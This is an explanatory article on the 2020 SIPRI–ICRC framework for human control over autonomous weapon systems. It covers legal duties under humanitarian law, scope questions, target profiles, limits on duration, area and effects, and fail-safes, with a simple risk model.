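# The SIPRI–ICRC framework of human control measures for autonomous weapons

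## The 2020 report and the problem it addresses

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, for example to defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and since 2014 governments have discussed at the United Nations what limits should apply to them. In June 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, published a joint report on the practical side of this question, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its partner was the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian body that works to protect people affected by war. In the report, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) asked what a person using an AWS must be able to do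 to stay in control of it, and which measures make that possible.

### What sets these weapons apart

With most weapons, a person chooses the target. A missile may take an hour to reach a bridge, but the person who launched it chose that bridge and knew roughly when the missile would hit. With an AWS, the last human decision comes earlier and determines less about the attack. A user activates the weapon by switching it into the mode in which it can apply force by itself. A user is anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack with the weapon, so the term covers commanders as well as operators. Once the weapon is active, its sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, shape, speed or radio emissions. It applies force when the readings fit its target profile, the set of sensor readings that makes it treat something as a target.

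When activating the weapon, the user therefore does not know the specific target, or the time and place of the force that follows. Vincent Boulanin, the report's lead author, described such weapons in a SIPRI press release (2020) as "triggered by the environment". Some loitering munitions, which are a cross between a missile and a drone, have a mode in which they wait over an area and attack radars whose signal fits a programmed signature, for example. The person who launches one knows what kind of radar it will attack and within what area, but learns only afterwards, if at all, which radar switched on first, when, and who was standing beside it.

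The definition has little to do with technical sophistication. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), existing AWS generally run on simple rule-based software. A landmine qualifies because the weight of a person or vehicle sets it off, but a drone that flies itself to a target someone has already chosen does not. The same review cites a SIPRI survey that found 154 weapons with autonomy in some part of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an AWS, and another 50 only recognized possible targets for a human operator, who then decided whether to attack.

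The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes current use of AWS as fairly restrained. Militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and operators watch almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the major exception. Armies laid them with far fewer precautions, and the harm to civilians led states to restrict or ban them by treaty. The ICRC also sees the restraints on other AWS loosening as militaries develop swarms and widen the range of targets and situations for these weapons.

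### The law a user has to apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs every attack, whatever the weapon. Its duties fall on people, not machines, and for an AWS those people are the users. Three of its rules matter most here.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralization would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship is a military objective by nature, while a bridge or a house becomes one only through its location, purpose or use. Wounded and surrendering fighters are protected from attack. A related rule forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include those not directed at a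 specific military objective and those whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

The rule of precautions in attack applies before and during an attack. Users must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

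### Numbers, context and predictability

Boulanin and colleagues see three linked difficulties in applying these rules with an AWS, and they label them numbers, context and predictability.

The difficulty with numbers arises because the rules require value judgments, while an AWS runs on measurements. This is clearest with proportionality. Expected civilian harm and military advantage are hard to quantify, and no fixed rate converts one into the other, so a person has to judge what is excessive. Distinction can require the same kind of judgment. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. If he means to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does so, but if he is stealing for his own gain, he keeps his protection. A sensor could register identical movements in both cases. Boulanin and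 colleagues accept that people may use statistical tools to inform a decision, but they and many of the experts they cite reject treating the calculation as the decision itself.

The context difficulty arises because the facts that make an attack lawful can change between the programming of the weapon and its activation, and again before the strike. A house stops being a military objective once enemy troops no longer use it. Civilians may walk up to a tank that stood alone an hour before. A user who picks each target can check for such changes shortly before firing, but the user of an AWS relies on planning assumptions made at activation, and the attack is lawful only if they are still true when the weapon fires. The duty to call off an attack is also harder to fulfil, because a user who cannot see the target has little chance of noticing that an assumption has failed.

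Predictability matters because users can limit a weapon's effects only if they can reasonably foresee them. The ICRC's 2019 review distinguishes predictability, which concerns how a system will perform in a particular circumstance, from reliability, which measures how often it fails. An AWS could work for years without a malfunction, striking only what fits its target profile, and its user would still not know at activation what it would hit. Even a fixed rule of the form "if x happens, do y" leads to different results depending on where and when x happens. Machine learning adds to the uncertainty because the user may also not know how the software arrives at its output. Some experts call weapons that would keep adapting their choice of targets after activation "unpredictable by design". An enemy can also exploit this weakness. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, points out in Grounded Curiosity's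 *Operationalising human control* that machine-learning systems are especially vulnerable to changes made to their surroundings to fool them.

Better technology would ease some of these difficulties more than others. A better sensor might detect a change in circumstances that a cruder one would miss, and thorough testing reduces uncertainty about how a weapon behaves. But neither can replace a judgment about whether civilian harm would be excessive. In the UN talks of 2019, Russia and the United States argued that autonomy could improve compliance with IHL, for example by making the use of force more precise. They may well be right about precision, but precision only means that a weapon hits the target it selects. The three difficulties concern whether the user had good grounds to think that any target it selected would be lawful to attack.

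### Where the report came from

Those talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. A group of governmental experts has led them since 2017. It is called the CCW expert group here and the GGE on LAWS, for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", in its own papers. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* how the group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, which the states in the treaty adopted that November. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under the one principle added in 2019, human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with the law,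 and the "quality and extent" of that interaction should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

The states could not agree on how much control that meant, of what kind, or at what stage. They also disagreed about whether additional law was needed. According to the chair's summary of the CCW GGE on LAWS (2019), some delegations thought the technology could create uncertainties for IHL, while others thought existing law was sufficient. Most states spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement" and insisted that the group remove "human control", as a stand-alone term, from its 2019 report. Boulanin and colleagues kept "human control", reasoning that it had wide support and that it directs attention to what people do with weapons, so the analysis would not go out of date with each new machine. They thought the rival terms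 expressed much the same concern.

SIPRI and the ICRC held an expert workshop in Stockholm on 17–18 June 2019. The report's acknowledgments name 29 speakers and participants, including Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, the North Macedonian diplomat who chaired the CCW expert group that year. Participants worked through fictional but realistic uses of AWS on land, at sea and in the air. They disagreed about whether engineering could one day overcome the three difficulties or whether these set a permanent legal limit on autonomy. But both camps expected users to apply the same three types of control in practice, which is a large part of why people who differ on the theory can use the resulting framework.

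Four people wrote the report, drawing on the discussions and further research. Boulanin, a political scientist, and Moa Peldán Carlsson, a research assistant, worked at SIPRI. Neil Davison had represented the ICRC throughout the UN discussions of autonomous weapons, and Netta Goussac, an international lawyer, moved from the ICRC to SIPRI in 2020. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the project.

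The findings are the views of the report's four authors, not the official position of SIPRI, the ICRC or the funders. The workshop participants did not endorse them, and they do not bind states. IHL does bind states, but the authors acknowledge that governments disagree about how many of the measures existing IHL requires. A state does not break the law merely by omitting one of the measures, but it does if its forces carry out attacks that violate the rules of distinction, proportionality or precautions.

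### What the measures have to achieve

The 2020 report bases its case for human control on ethics and military need as well as law. One ethical argument concerns results, above all the danger that unpredictable weapons pose to civilians. Another concerns how the decision is made: someone who uses lethal force should intend the outcome, be able to answer for it and recognize the human dignity of those it is used against. An AWS separates the decision from its consequences in time, space and understanding, and in the report's view the ethical concern is most acute when the targets are people. The military argument is that commanders want weapons that serve their plan and do not endanger their own troops, and unforeseeable effects make both harder to achieve.

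Boulanin and colleagues derive a two-part requirement from these grounds. First, users must be able to foresee with "reasonable certainty" what effects the weapon will have in the place where they mean to use it, which requires sufficient understanding of both the weapon and the place. Second, the force applied in each attack must reflect the users' own "judgement and intent" (also called agency in the report), which requires effective influence over how the weapon functions in that attack.

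Meeting one part of the requirement does not guarantee meeting the other. An operator who can stop the weapon but does not know what it will treat as a target has some influence but no certainty. A commander who receives an excellent forecast of a weapon's effects and approves the attack without thinking about it has certainty but has not exercised judgment. The 2020 report does not quantify "reasonable", and states and experts disagree over how much the requirement demands. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a later draft of possible rules, also uses a general phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

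The measures that serve the requirement fall into three types:

- **Weapon parameters:** limits set on the weapon itself.
- **Environment of use:** controls on the place where the weapon operates and on who and what is there during that time.
- **Human–machine interaction:** supervision of the operating weapon by people who can intervene.

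## Setting the scope: which weapon, whose control, and when the attack begins

Before checking any measure, an assessor has to decide whether the weapon counts as an AWS in the planned use, which people are its users, and when the attack starts and ends. An assessor who gets one of these wrong, for example by studying the wrong operator or too short a period, can check every later item carefully and still miss the danger.

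### Does the framework apply?

The quickest test is to ask what a person decides about each target. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four types of human choice, building on a scale by Daniele Amoroso and others. A drone that searches for and attacks enemy radars could work in any of these ways.

| Type | What the person does | With the radar-hunting drone | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about every target before any use of force | The operator studies the signals and picks each radar | Remote-controlled weapon |
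| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that the machine provides | The software lists five radars and the operator picks two | Remote-controlled, if the choice is a real one |
| 3 | Approves a target that the machine has selected | The software proposes one radar and waits for a yes | Remote-controlled, if the approval is a real one |
| 4 | Can override, veto or cancel | The drone attacks unless the operator stops it | AWS |

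Types 2 and 3 are the hardest to classify. Boulanin and colleagues count them as remote control only if the person's deliberation about the specific target is "adequate and meaningful". If the person rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, the weapon may in effect be an AWS "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. For example, if an operator receives a new proposal every few seconds, has never refused a proposal, and sees a symbol on a map but not the surroundings, the machine determines what the drone hits, even though a person presses a button before every strike.

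Boulanin and colleagues set no threshold for adequate deliberation, so the assessor needs evidence of how approval works in practice. An approval button alone is weak evidence of deliberation, since people tend to accept what a machine proposes. Useful evidence includes how long the operator has for each decision, what the operator can see apart from the machine's own output, and how often operators in trials reject a deliberately wrong proposal.

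The four types also leave out weapons that nobody can stop, such as a mine or a munition with no radio link. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, use a similar scale with a fifth level for a weapon that selects and attacks targets based on goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement. Such a weapon clearly meets the definition of an AWS, even though it is not among the four types. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this level incompatible with meaningful human control. Boulanin and colleagues are slightly more permissive and think users might do without supervision in some narrow cases where the weapon attacks only objects and other controls give enough certainty.

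States drew their own boundary in the December 2025 draft elements of the CCW GGE on LAWS, which describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The draft adds that a system stays in scope even if a person sets the parameters of its targets. An operator who tells a drone to attack only one kind of radar has therefore not chosen the target. Someone has approved the target profile of almost every AWS, so hardly any weapon would qualify if that counted as choosing the target. The word "lethal" does not exclude a weapon used only to destroy equipment.

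The December 2025 draft deals less well with rubber-stamping. A July 2024 draft also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". In its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed this clause as a guard against loopholes, but the December text omits it. Read literally, that text leaves out a weapon whose operator approves every strike without thinking, because the operator has still intervened. The 2020 framework would cover such a weapon. The broader reading is the better one for an assessor to follow, because a weapon wrongly left out gets no check, while an unnecessary assessment only takes some staff time.

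The expert group adopted its final wording by consensus on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the characterization now covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates shortly before adoption that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode could therefore fall within the characterization even if its designers meant that mode only as a backup. The 2020 framework depends more on which mode the user activates, so an assessor should examine each mode separately.

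The chair also clarified that a system remains in scope if people name a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. He contrasted this with a "specific group of targets" that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. For the drone, "any air-defence radar in this valley" is a category, while "the three radars we located this morning" is a specific group.

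The words "operating together" also leave unclear what counts as part of the weapon. The December draft required a "functionally integrated" combination, which, on Sari's reading, left out equipment a weapon can work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a networked force, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a separate unit may fire, and these roles can change from one engagement to the next. An assessor should therefore list every sensor and piece of software that can affect which target the weapon strikes. Otherwise the assessment may cover the launcher but omit the program that found the target.

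### Who the users are, and what they must control

For the drone's attack, analysts compile the radar signatures, planners choose the area and the hours, a legal adviser reads the plan, a commander approves it, and an operator activates the drone and watches it. The attack's users are the people who plan it, decide on it or carry it out. They don't include an engineer who wrote the software years earlier, even though that work determines what the users can do.

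Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting who took part in the Stockholm workshop, describes control over the use of force as spread among people who act at different phases of the targeting process, including mission planning. Boulanin and colleagues draw on her account. Even with ordinary weapons, the person who fires may depend on others to identify the target and assess the likely harm to civilians. An assessor who looks only at the person who fires will overlook many of the decisions that shape the attack.

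Boulanin and colleagues accept this description and want safeguards at several points in the chain of command. But they insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. If displaced families set up camp beside a radar after the planning is done, for example, someone still has to notice and act. Spreading control across many people also carries an ethical risk, since each may feel less responsible for the result. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want the division of roles to reinforce control over the weapon.

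Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar criticism of what they call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. They think it helps little with targets of opportunity, which turn up during an operation, and is deeply problematic where civilians are present. They make an exception for objectives that planners already know exist and can map with reasonable certainty. In their view, people have in effect made the targeting decision for these objectives in advance, so they would let the machine select the target as long as a person approves it before the attack.

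Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the planners knew. A planner who specifies a type of radar, rather than a particular radar they have located, has chosen only a rule for finding targets. The more a plan relies on such rules, the more control someone needs while the weapon is operating.

The assessor also has to be clear about whether these people are meant to control the weapon as a whole, its functions of selecting and attacking targets, or the consequences of a specific attack. Boulanin and colleagues settle on the weapon's use in a specific attack and the consequences of that attack. By this standard, even an operator who steers the drone perfectly may have too little control. For each user, the assessor can write down what that person decides, on what information, and how old the information will be when the drone strikes. The age of the information will often show where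 the plan is weakest.

### When the attack starts

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. When a soldier fires a rifle, the decision, the shot and the harm happen almost at once, so it rarely matters when the attack starts. With an autonomous weapon system (AWS), they can be hours apart, and lawyers disagree about which moment counts as the start of the attack.

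Boulanin and colleagues argue that the attack starts at activation. From then on, any person or object in the area that fits the target profile is "directly endangered", even if the sensors have not yet detected it. The phrase comes from a 1982 survey by the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, whose members generally felt that a laid mine amounts to an attack whenever it directly endangers someone.

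A rival interpretation is that the attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target. This has some appeal because the weapon has not singled anyone out before then. Boulanin and colleagues record the objection that an act can qualify as an attack even if its consequences never materialize. For example, a mine puts people in danger even if nobody steps on it.

Suppose a commander activates the drone at 06:00 for a six-hour patrol. At 10:30 it detects a signal that fits its target profile, and ten seconds later it strikes. If the attack starts at activation, it lasts six hours, unless someone ends it earlier, and covers everywhere the drone may strike. If it starts at detection, it lasts ten seconds.

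Suppose that at 09:00 a bus brings workers to a building site beside the radar. If the attack has begun by then, the users' duty to call off a disproportionate attack already applies, and the assessor has to ask how the users would learn about the bus and what they could do about it. If the attack starts at detection, that duty applies only from 10:30, which leaves users ten seconds to act. The more general duty to take constant care to spare civilians would still cover the earlier hours, but it is less specific. The detection view also fits poorly with the rules on precautions, which address people who plan and decide on attacks, because no person is making a decision at 10:30.

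Treating activation as the start of the attack can also weaken some legal constraints. If the drone carries four missiles and the whole patrol is one attack, a user might weigh all the expected civilian harm against all the expected military advantage, so one valuable strike could offset another that would have been excessive by itself. A user might also argue that a single decision at 06:00 supplied all the judgment and intent the attack required. If each detection instead starts a new attack, each strike needs its own justification. The safest course is to assess the whole period from activation and also judge proportionality for each strike the users can foresee within it.

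The dispute over whether an attack begins when a weapon is activated or when it detects a target hardly matters for some weapons. When a crew switches on a ship's defences as a missile approaches, the two moments are seconds apart. The dispute matters more for weapons that wait longer for a target, such as mines, which can wait for years.

### From study to post-use

An assessor may also come to a weapon long before anyone plans an attack with it. Boulanin and colleagues therefore set out the phases of a weapon's life, drawing on the CCW expert group's 2018 report. They speak of five phases but list six, which they number from 0 to 5:

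- **Phase 0, study:** officials identify the technical requirements.
- **Phase 1, research and development:** engineers determine the weapon's technical characteristics.
- **Phase 2, acquisition:** the armed forces test and verify the weapon, and lawyers complete the final legal review.
- **Phase 3, deployment:** the armed forces train users and introduce operating procedures, and planners define the objectives, target profiles and rules of engagement for a mission.
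- **Phase 4, use:** the weapon operates from activation until the attack is completed, aborted or terminated.
- **Phase 5, post-use:** the armed forces assess the effects and draw lessons.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that the use phase should determine what happens in the other phases, and they object to delegates' tendency in international discussions to give all the phases equal importance. The assessor therefore has to work backwards from a specific attack. If the drone's users must be able to call off a strike, engineers have to provide a communication link and a display that gives users enough information to decide. User trials then show whether operators can follow what the drone is doing. If they cannot, the design or the planned use has to change.

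Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review each new weapon and determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues want legal reviewers involved while engineers are still designing the weapon, so that the reviewers can help turn legal requirements into technical ones. The choice of scope also affects what needs review. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that the broad 2026 wording could subject sensors and other equipment to legal review merely because they may contribute to an autonomous weapon's targeting.

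Boulanin and colleagues also chart which measures belong to design, deployment and use. In design, engineers limit the types of target and the target profile, make the area and duration of operation adjustable, and build in fail-safe functions and ways for people to supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it. In deployment, users set the mission's limits, including where and for how long the weapon may operate, what it may attack, and how people will supervise it. In use, they monitor the surroundings, keep protected persons and objects out of the area, enforce exclusion zones, and remain able to veto a strike, take back control or deactivate the weapon.

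Measures at the later stages often depend on earlier ones. An operator can shorten the drone's patrol only if engineers built in a way to do so, and an adjustable timer does not shorten the patrol if planners leave it at its maximum. Engineers can do little about the environment, because they do not know where a commander will use the drone or who will be there. An assessor who works mainly from the manufacturer's documents will therefore find plenty of evidence about the weapon's limits but hardly any about the place of attack, so someone has to supply that evidence for each mission.

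## Checking the limits on the weapon: targets, duration, area, effects and fail-safes

Boulanin and colleagues sort weapon parameters, the limits on the weapon itself, into four groups: the target type and target profile, the area and duration of operation, the weapon's effects, and fail-safe functions. Fail-safes stop the weapon or make it return when something goes wrong. In 2020 they found that people could restrict where, when and for how long every existing autonomous weapon system operated and what it could attack, but only some systems had fail-safes.

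For each limit, an assessor needs evidence both of what the engineers made possible and of what planners or operators chose for this attack.

| Limit | Engineers, in design | Planners and operators, for the mission | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type and profile | Determine which sensor readings can trigger the weapon | Choose the targets and the no-strike list | Trial results with civilian objects as well as real targets |
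| Duration and area | Build in an adjustable clock and boundary | Enter the hours and the map limits | The settings as loaded, and trials of what the weapon does at the limit |
| Effects | Determine the warhead and how many munitions fit | Choose the load and any cap on strikes | Damage tests in surroundings like those of the attack |
| Fail-safes | Build in stop, return and self-destruct functions | Set the conditions that trigger them | Trials with a cut radio link, false position data and deliberate faults |

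### Target type and target profile

The target type is the category of thing that people mean to attack, such as enemy air-defence radars, while the target profile contains only the sensor readings that represent it. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) uses mines to show how far the two can differ. An anti-personnel mine may explode under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything above 150 kg. The anti-vehicle profile is narrower because fewer things are that heavy, but neither mine can detect whether the weight belongs to an enemy, so a child can set off the anti-personnel mine and a farmer's tractor can set off the anti-vehicle mine.

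The assessor therefore needs a list of what the users want to hit and a list of everything else that fits the profile. For the radar-hunting drone, the engineers should be able to say whether the radar of an airport, weather station or fishing boat could match the programmed signature. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander may intend to use it against armoured vehicles, but civilian cars also fit the profile. A commander who does not know this cannot judge the likely civilian harm.

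A very narrow target profile can miss a real target whose readings fall slightly outside it, while a cruder one matches more civilian objects and so requires tighter control over where the weapon operates. The ICRC's 2019 review describes a similar trade-off in self-driving cars. Some cars braked for hazards that did not exist, but software less prone to false alarms can also miss real hazards. In a fatal accident in 2018, a car failed to identify a pedestrian and did not brake. Commanders whose drones keep returning without finding a target have a reason to ask for a looser profile. The assessor should ask how often the weapon misses real targets and how often it wrongly matches other objects, with both rates measured at the setting the mission will use.

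### Objects that are military by nature

A narrow target profile cannot make up for a badly chosen target type. Recognition software might identify one model of bus almost without error but be unable to detect whether it is carrying soldiers or schoolchildren.

The ICRC's position paper argues for limiting target types because a target's legal status can change between the weapon's activation and the strike. The ICRC argues that users can realistically judge at activation whether a later strike will be lawful only for objects whose status is likely to stay the same until then. In practice, these are military objectives by nature, such as weapons, military radars, tanks, fighter jets and warships. A bridge, by contrast, may become a military objective because enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds the example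 of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike, though its shape and engine heat stay the same throughout.

Objects can also become military objectives because of how the enemy intends to use them. The signs of such an intention vary too much to capture in a general target profile. Additional Protocol I also requires that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes be presumed civilian in case of doubt.

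Military objectives by nature also tend to be easier to tell apart from civilian objects. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off, with one meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

Being recognizable and having a stable legal status are separate advantages. The utility truck has neither, and a bridge has only the first. An engineer could write a good profile for a bridge because it has a distinctive shape and does not move, but the profile would not capture the military situation that makes attacking it lawful.

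Boulanin and colleagues take a similar but slightly more flexible view. They think a user who activates a weapon against warships or incoming missiles may reasonably assume that everything fitting the target profile will be a military objective, provided this is unlikely to change while the weapon operates. They think this assumption cannot remain valid for a bridge without real-time controls on the environment. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict all AWS to military objectives by nature, a limit that earlier versions of the draft elements contained.

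Even military objectives by nature need some checking, because destroying them must offer a definite military advantage at the time. An abandoned tank rusting beside a road may offer none, though it still has the shape of a tank. A target profile that also requires a warm engine would exclude most such wrecks.

Lawyers also disagree about how much a user can settle at activation. The ICRC expects users to assess every possible strike in advance. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and establishing which particular object it is. Sari argues that the duty concerns the actual object selected for attack, so nobody can complete the verification before the weapon has identified that object.

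The disagreement matters less for military objectives by nature. A commander can decide before launch that enemy air-defence radars are military objectives, which leaves mainly the factual question of whether the drone has found one. Whether a requisitioned bus is a military objective is a legal question that is still open when the weapon finds the bus, and it cannot be settled from a sensor reading.

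### No-strike lists and civilian look-alikes

Boulanin and colleagues also suggest programming the weapon with no-strike lists that mark protected buildings, such as schools and hospitals, and areas where civilians are likely to be. The lists rely on prior mapping, so they work best for things that stay in one place. They cannot track a moving ambulance, and they may omit a clinic that opened in a basement last week. A building that is not on the list may therefore still be protected.

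The assessor can check who compiled the list, when, and from what sources. A trial can then test whether the weapon holds its fire when a matching target appears inside a marked zone, and whether it still does so when its position data are wrong. The size of the zone also matters, because a warhead that explodes just outside a hospital's boundary can still kill people inside.

No-strike lists do little to protect civilian objects that resemble the target and could turn up anywhere in the area. The ICRC considers using an AWS against a type of military vehicle an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon. It takes the same view of activating an AWS without knowing what else could trigger it. Boulanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about target profiles that cover both military and civilian vehicles, unless someone can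 reliably keep every civilian vehicle of that type out of the area.

### Duration and area

Limits on duration and area restrict how long and where the weapon can apply force by itself. Planners can program these limits, or users can impose them directly by fixing the weapon in place, steering it by remote control, or switching it off remotely after a set time. Area limits also control the environment of use, because they determine which people and objects the weapon can encounter.

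A larger area or a longer operation makes the result harder to predict because the weapon encounters more objects and so has more chances of making a wrong match. The users' information also becomes less reliable, because they know some parts of a large area less well and because people and vehicles move over time. The ICRC's 2019 review recommends limits on time and area because they reduce a system's exposure to variations in its surroundings.

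These limits can fail in ordinary ways. A drone that has lost its satellite signal may not detect that it has crossed the boundary, and a remote switch does not work without a radio link. The assessor should also find out whether the boundary restricts where the drone flies or where its munitions can land.

A simple model, devised for this report and not taken from Boulanin and colleagues, shows how duration, area and the target profile together affect the risk of wrongful matches. Suppose civilian look-alikes arrive at a rate of a per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon operates over an area A for a time T and wrongly matches each arrival with probability q. The expected number of arrivals is a·A·T, so the expected number of wrongful matches is a·A·T·q. If the arrivals and errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one wrongful match is 1 − exp(−aATq).

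If a = 0.02, there is one look-alike an hour for every 50 km², and if q = 0.05, the weapon wrongly matches one in twenty of them.

| Area | Duration | Expected arrivals | Expected wrongful matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 2 hours | 1 | 0.05 | about 5% |
| 25 km² | 6 hours | 3 | 0.15 | about 14% |
| 100 km² | 2 hours | 4 | 0.20 | about 18% |
| 100 km² | 6 hours | 12 | 0.60 | about 45% |

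The weapon is the same in every row, so planners can learn little about the danger of a particular mission from a trial report that gives only the weapon's error rate. They can trade one limit for another. Over 100 km², they could bring the chance back to about 5% by cutting the patrol from six hours to half an hour. To keep the six hours, they would need a profile with an error rate of about 0.4% instead of 5%.

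Such an error rate is also hard to demonstrate. A weapon with a true error rate of 5% would still have almost a 5% chance of completing 60 independent trials without a wrong match. Ruling out a rate of 0.4% with similar confidence would take about 720 error-free trials, all in conditions like those of the mission.

The formula relies on several assumptions that often fail in war:

- **The area starts empty.** The model counts only arrivals. If 10 look-alikes were already in the 100 km² at activation, the chance over six hours would rise from 45% to about 67%.
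- **Arrivals are steady.** Traffic varies with the time of day, and an attack on a town can fill the roads with fleeing families within minutes. An average taken from a quiet week would then be far too low.
- **The weapon detects each object and judges it once.** A drone that sees only part of the area at a time will encounter fewer objects than the formula assumes. But a drone that circles may examine the same truck repeatedly. If each look carried an independent 5% chance of error, 20 looks would bring the chance of a wrong match to 64%.
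- **Errors are independent.** Suppose instead that the 5% error rate comes from fog that occurs on one day in twenty and makes every look-alike match. The average over many missions of 100 km² and six hours would still be 0.6 wrongful matches, but 19 missions in 20 would have none, and the remaining one would have about 12.
- **Nobody interferes.** An enemy who learns the profile can make civilian objects resemble targets, which raises the error rate on purpose.

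The model counts matches rather than strikes, but a drone with one munition can make only one wrongful strike, and it may hit a real target first. The model also leaves out civilians near a real target and targets that lose their military status during the patrol. It is most useful for comparing plans and for checking whether anyone has estimated the rate of civilian traffic.

### Effects

Limits on effects restrict how much damage the weapon can do, both in each strike and in total. Boulanin and colleagues expect a user to know at least the type and number of munitions the weapon can deliver. Engineers determine most of this, but planners may be able to choose a smaller warhead, load fewer munitions or cap the number of strikes. The ICRC wants new rules to limit the number of engagements as well as the duration and area of use.

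It cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as a precedent. The treaty's ban does not cover a munition with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. These conditions combine limits on number and targeting with a requirement for fail-safes.

A cap on strikes limits the total damage, but only if it covers everything the users launch. Twenty drones with one munition each can strike twenty times, even though each drone stays within a limit of one strike. The assessor should therefore count munitions across the whole attack.

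The effect of a single munition also depends on where it explodes. A warhead that would scatter fragments over an empty field may bring down a wall in a town or cut the power to a hospital, and the user of an AWS does not know the exact spot in advance. Boulanin and colleagues therefore link the size of the affected area to the presence of people. Damage tests on a desert range are weak evidence of a weapon's effects in a town, and the assessor should judge the effects at the worst place within the boundary where something could match the target profile.

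### Fail-safe functions

A fail-safe makes the weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set area when it leaves its permitted area, runs past its permitted time or malfunctions. The ICRC's 2019 review adds entry into an unknown environment as a possible trigger. Engineers build these functions, and users can adjust them before launch. A 1907 treaty on contact mines at sea already required mines to become harmless in some situations where their users had lost control of them.

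A fail-safe action can itself cause harm. The 2019 review gives the example of a self-driving car that stops immediately at speed on a busy highway. A drone cannot simply stop in the air, and one that destroys itself when its radio link fails may be above a village at the time. A US standard for industrial robots addresses a comparable danger by requiring that a loss of power not make a robot drop a load that could injure an operator. For each fail-safe, the assessor should ask what triggers it, what the weapon then does, and where the weapon could be when that happens.

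Fail-safes may also conflict with the mission. If the drone returns home whenever it loses its link, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, so commanders have a reason to let it continue by itself. That choice may be defensible, but the assessor should then disregard any safeguard that depends on the link.

The ICRC considers an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism essential where users cannot supervise the weapon and intervene in time. It also wants such weapons to have a backup that ends their ability to function as an AWS once they no longer serve their military purpose. But it does not think these features alone meet the duty to take all feasible precautions. If another available weapon would let a person call off the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the commander to choose that weapon.

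Fail-safes respond only to conditions that the weapon can measure, such as its position, the time or a fault in its circuits. If the drone mistakes an airport radar for a military one while working properly within its permitted area and hours, the fail-safe does not activate.

### Features that make the limits less reliable

Some design features, such as mobility, make all of these limits harder to rely on. Planners can survey and clear the ground around a fixed gun, but a drone searching a valley encounters places nobody has inspected. Boulanin and colleagues therefore consider limits on time and area critical for mobile weapons, but warn that these may not be enough by themselves.

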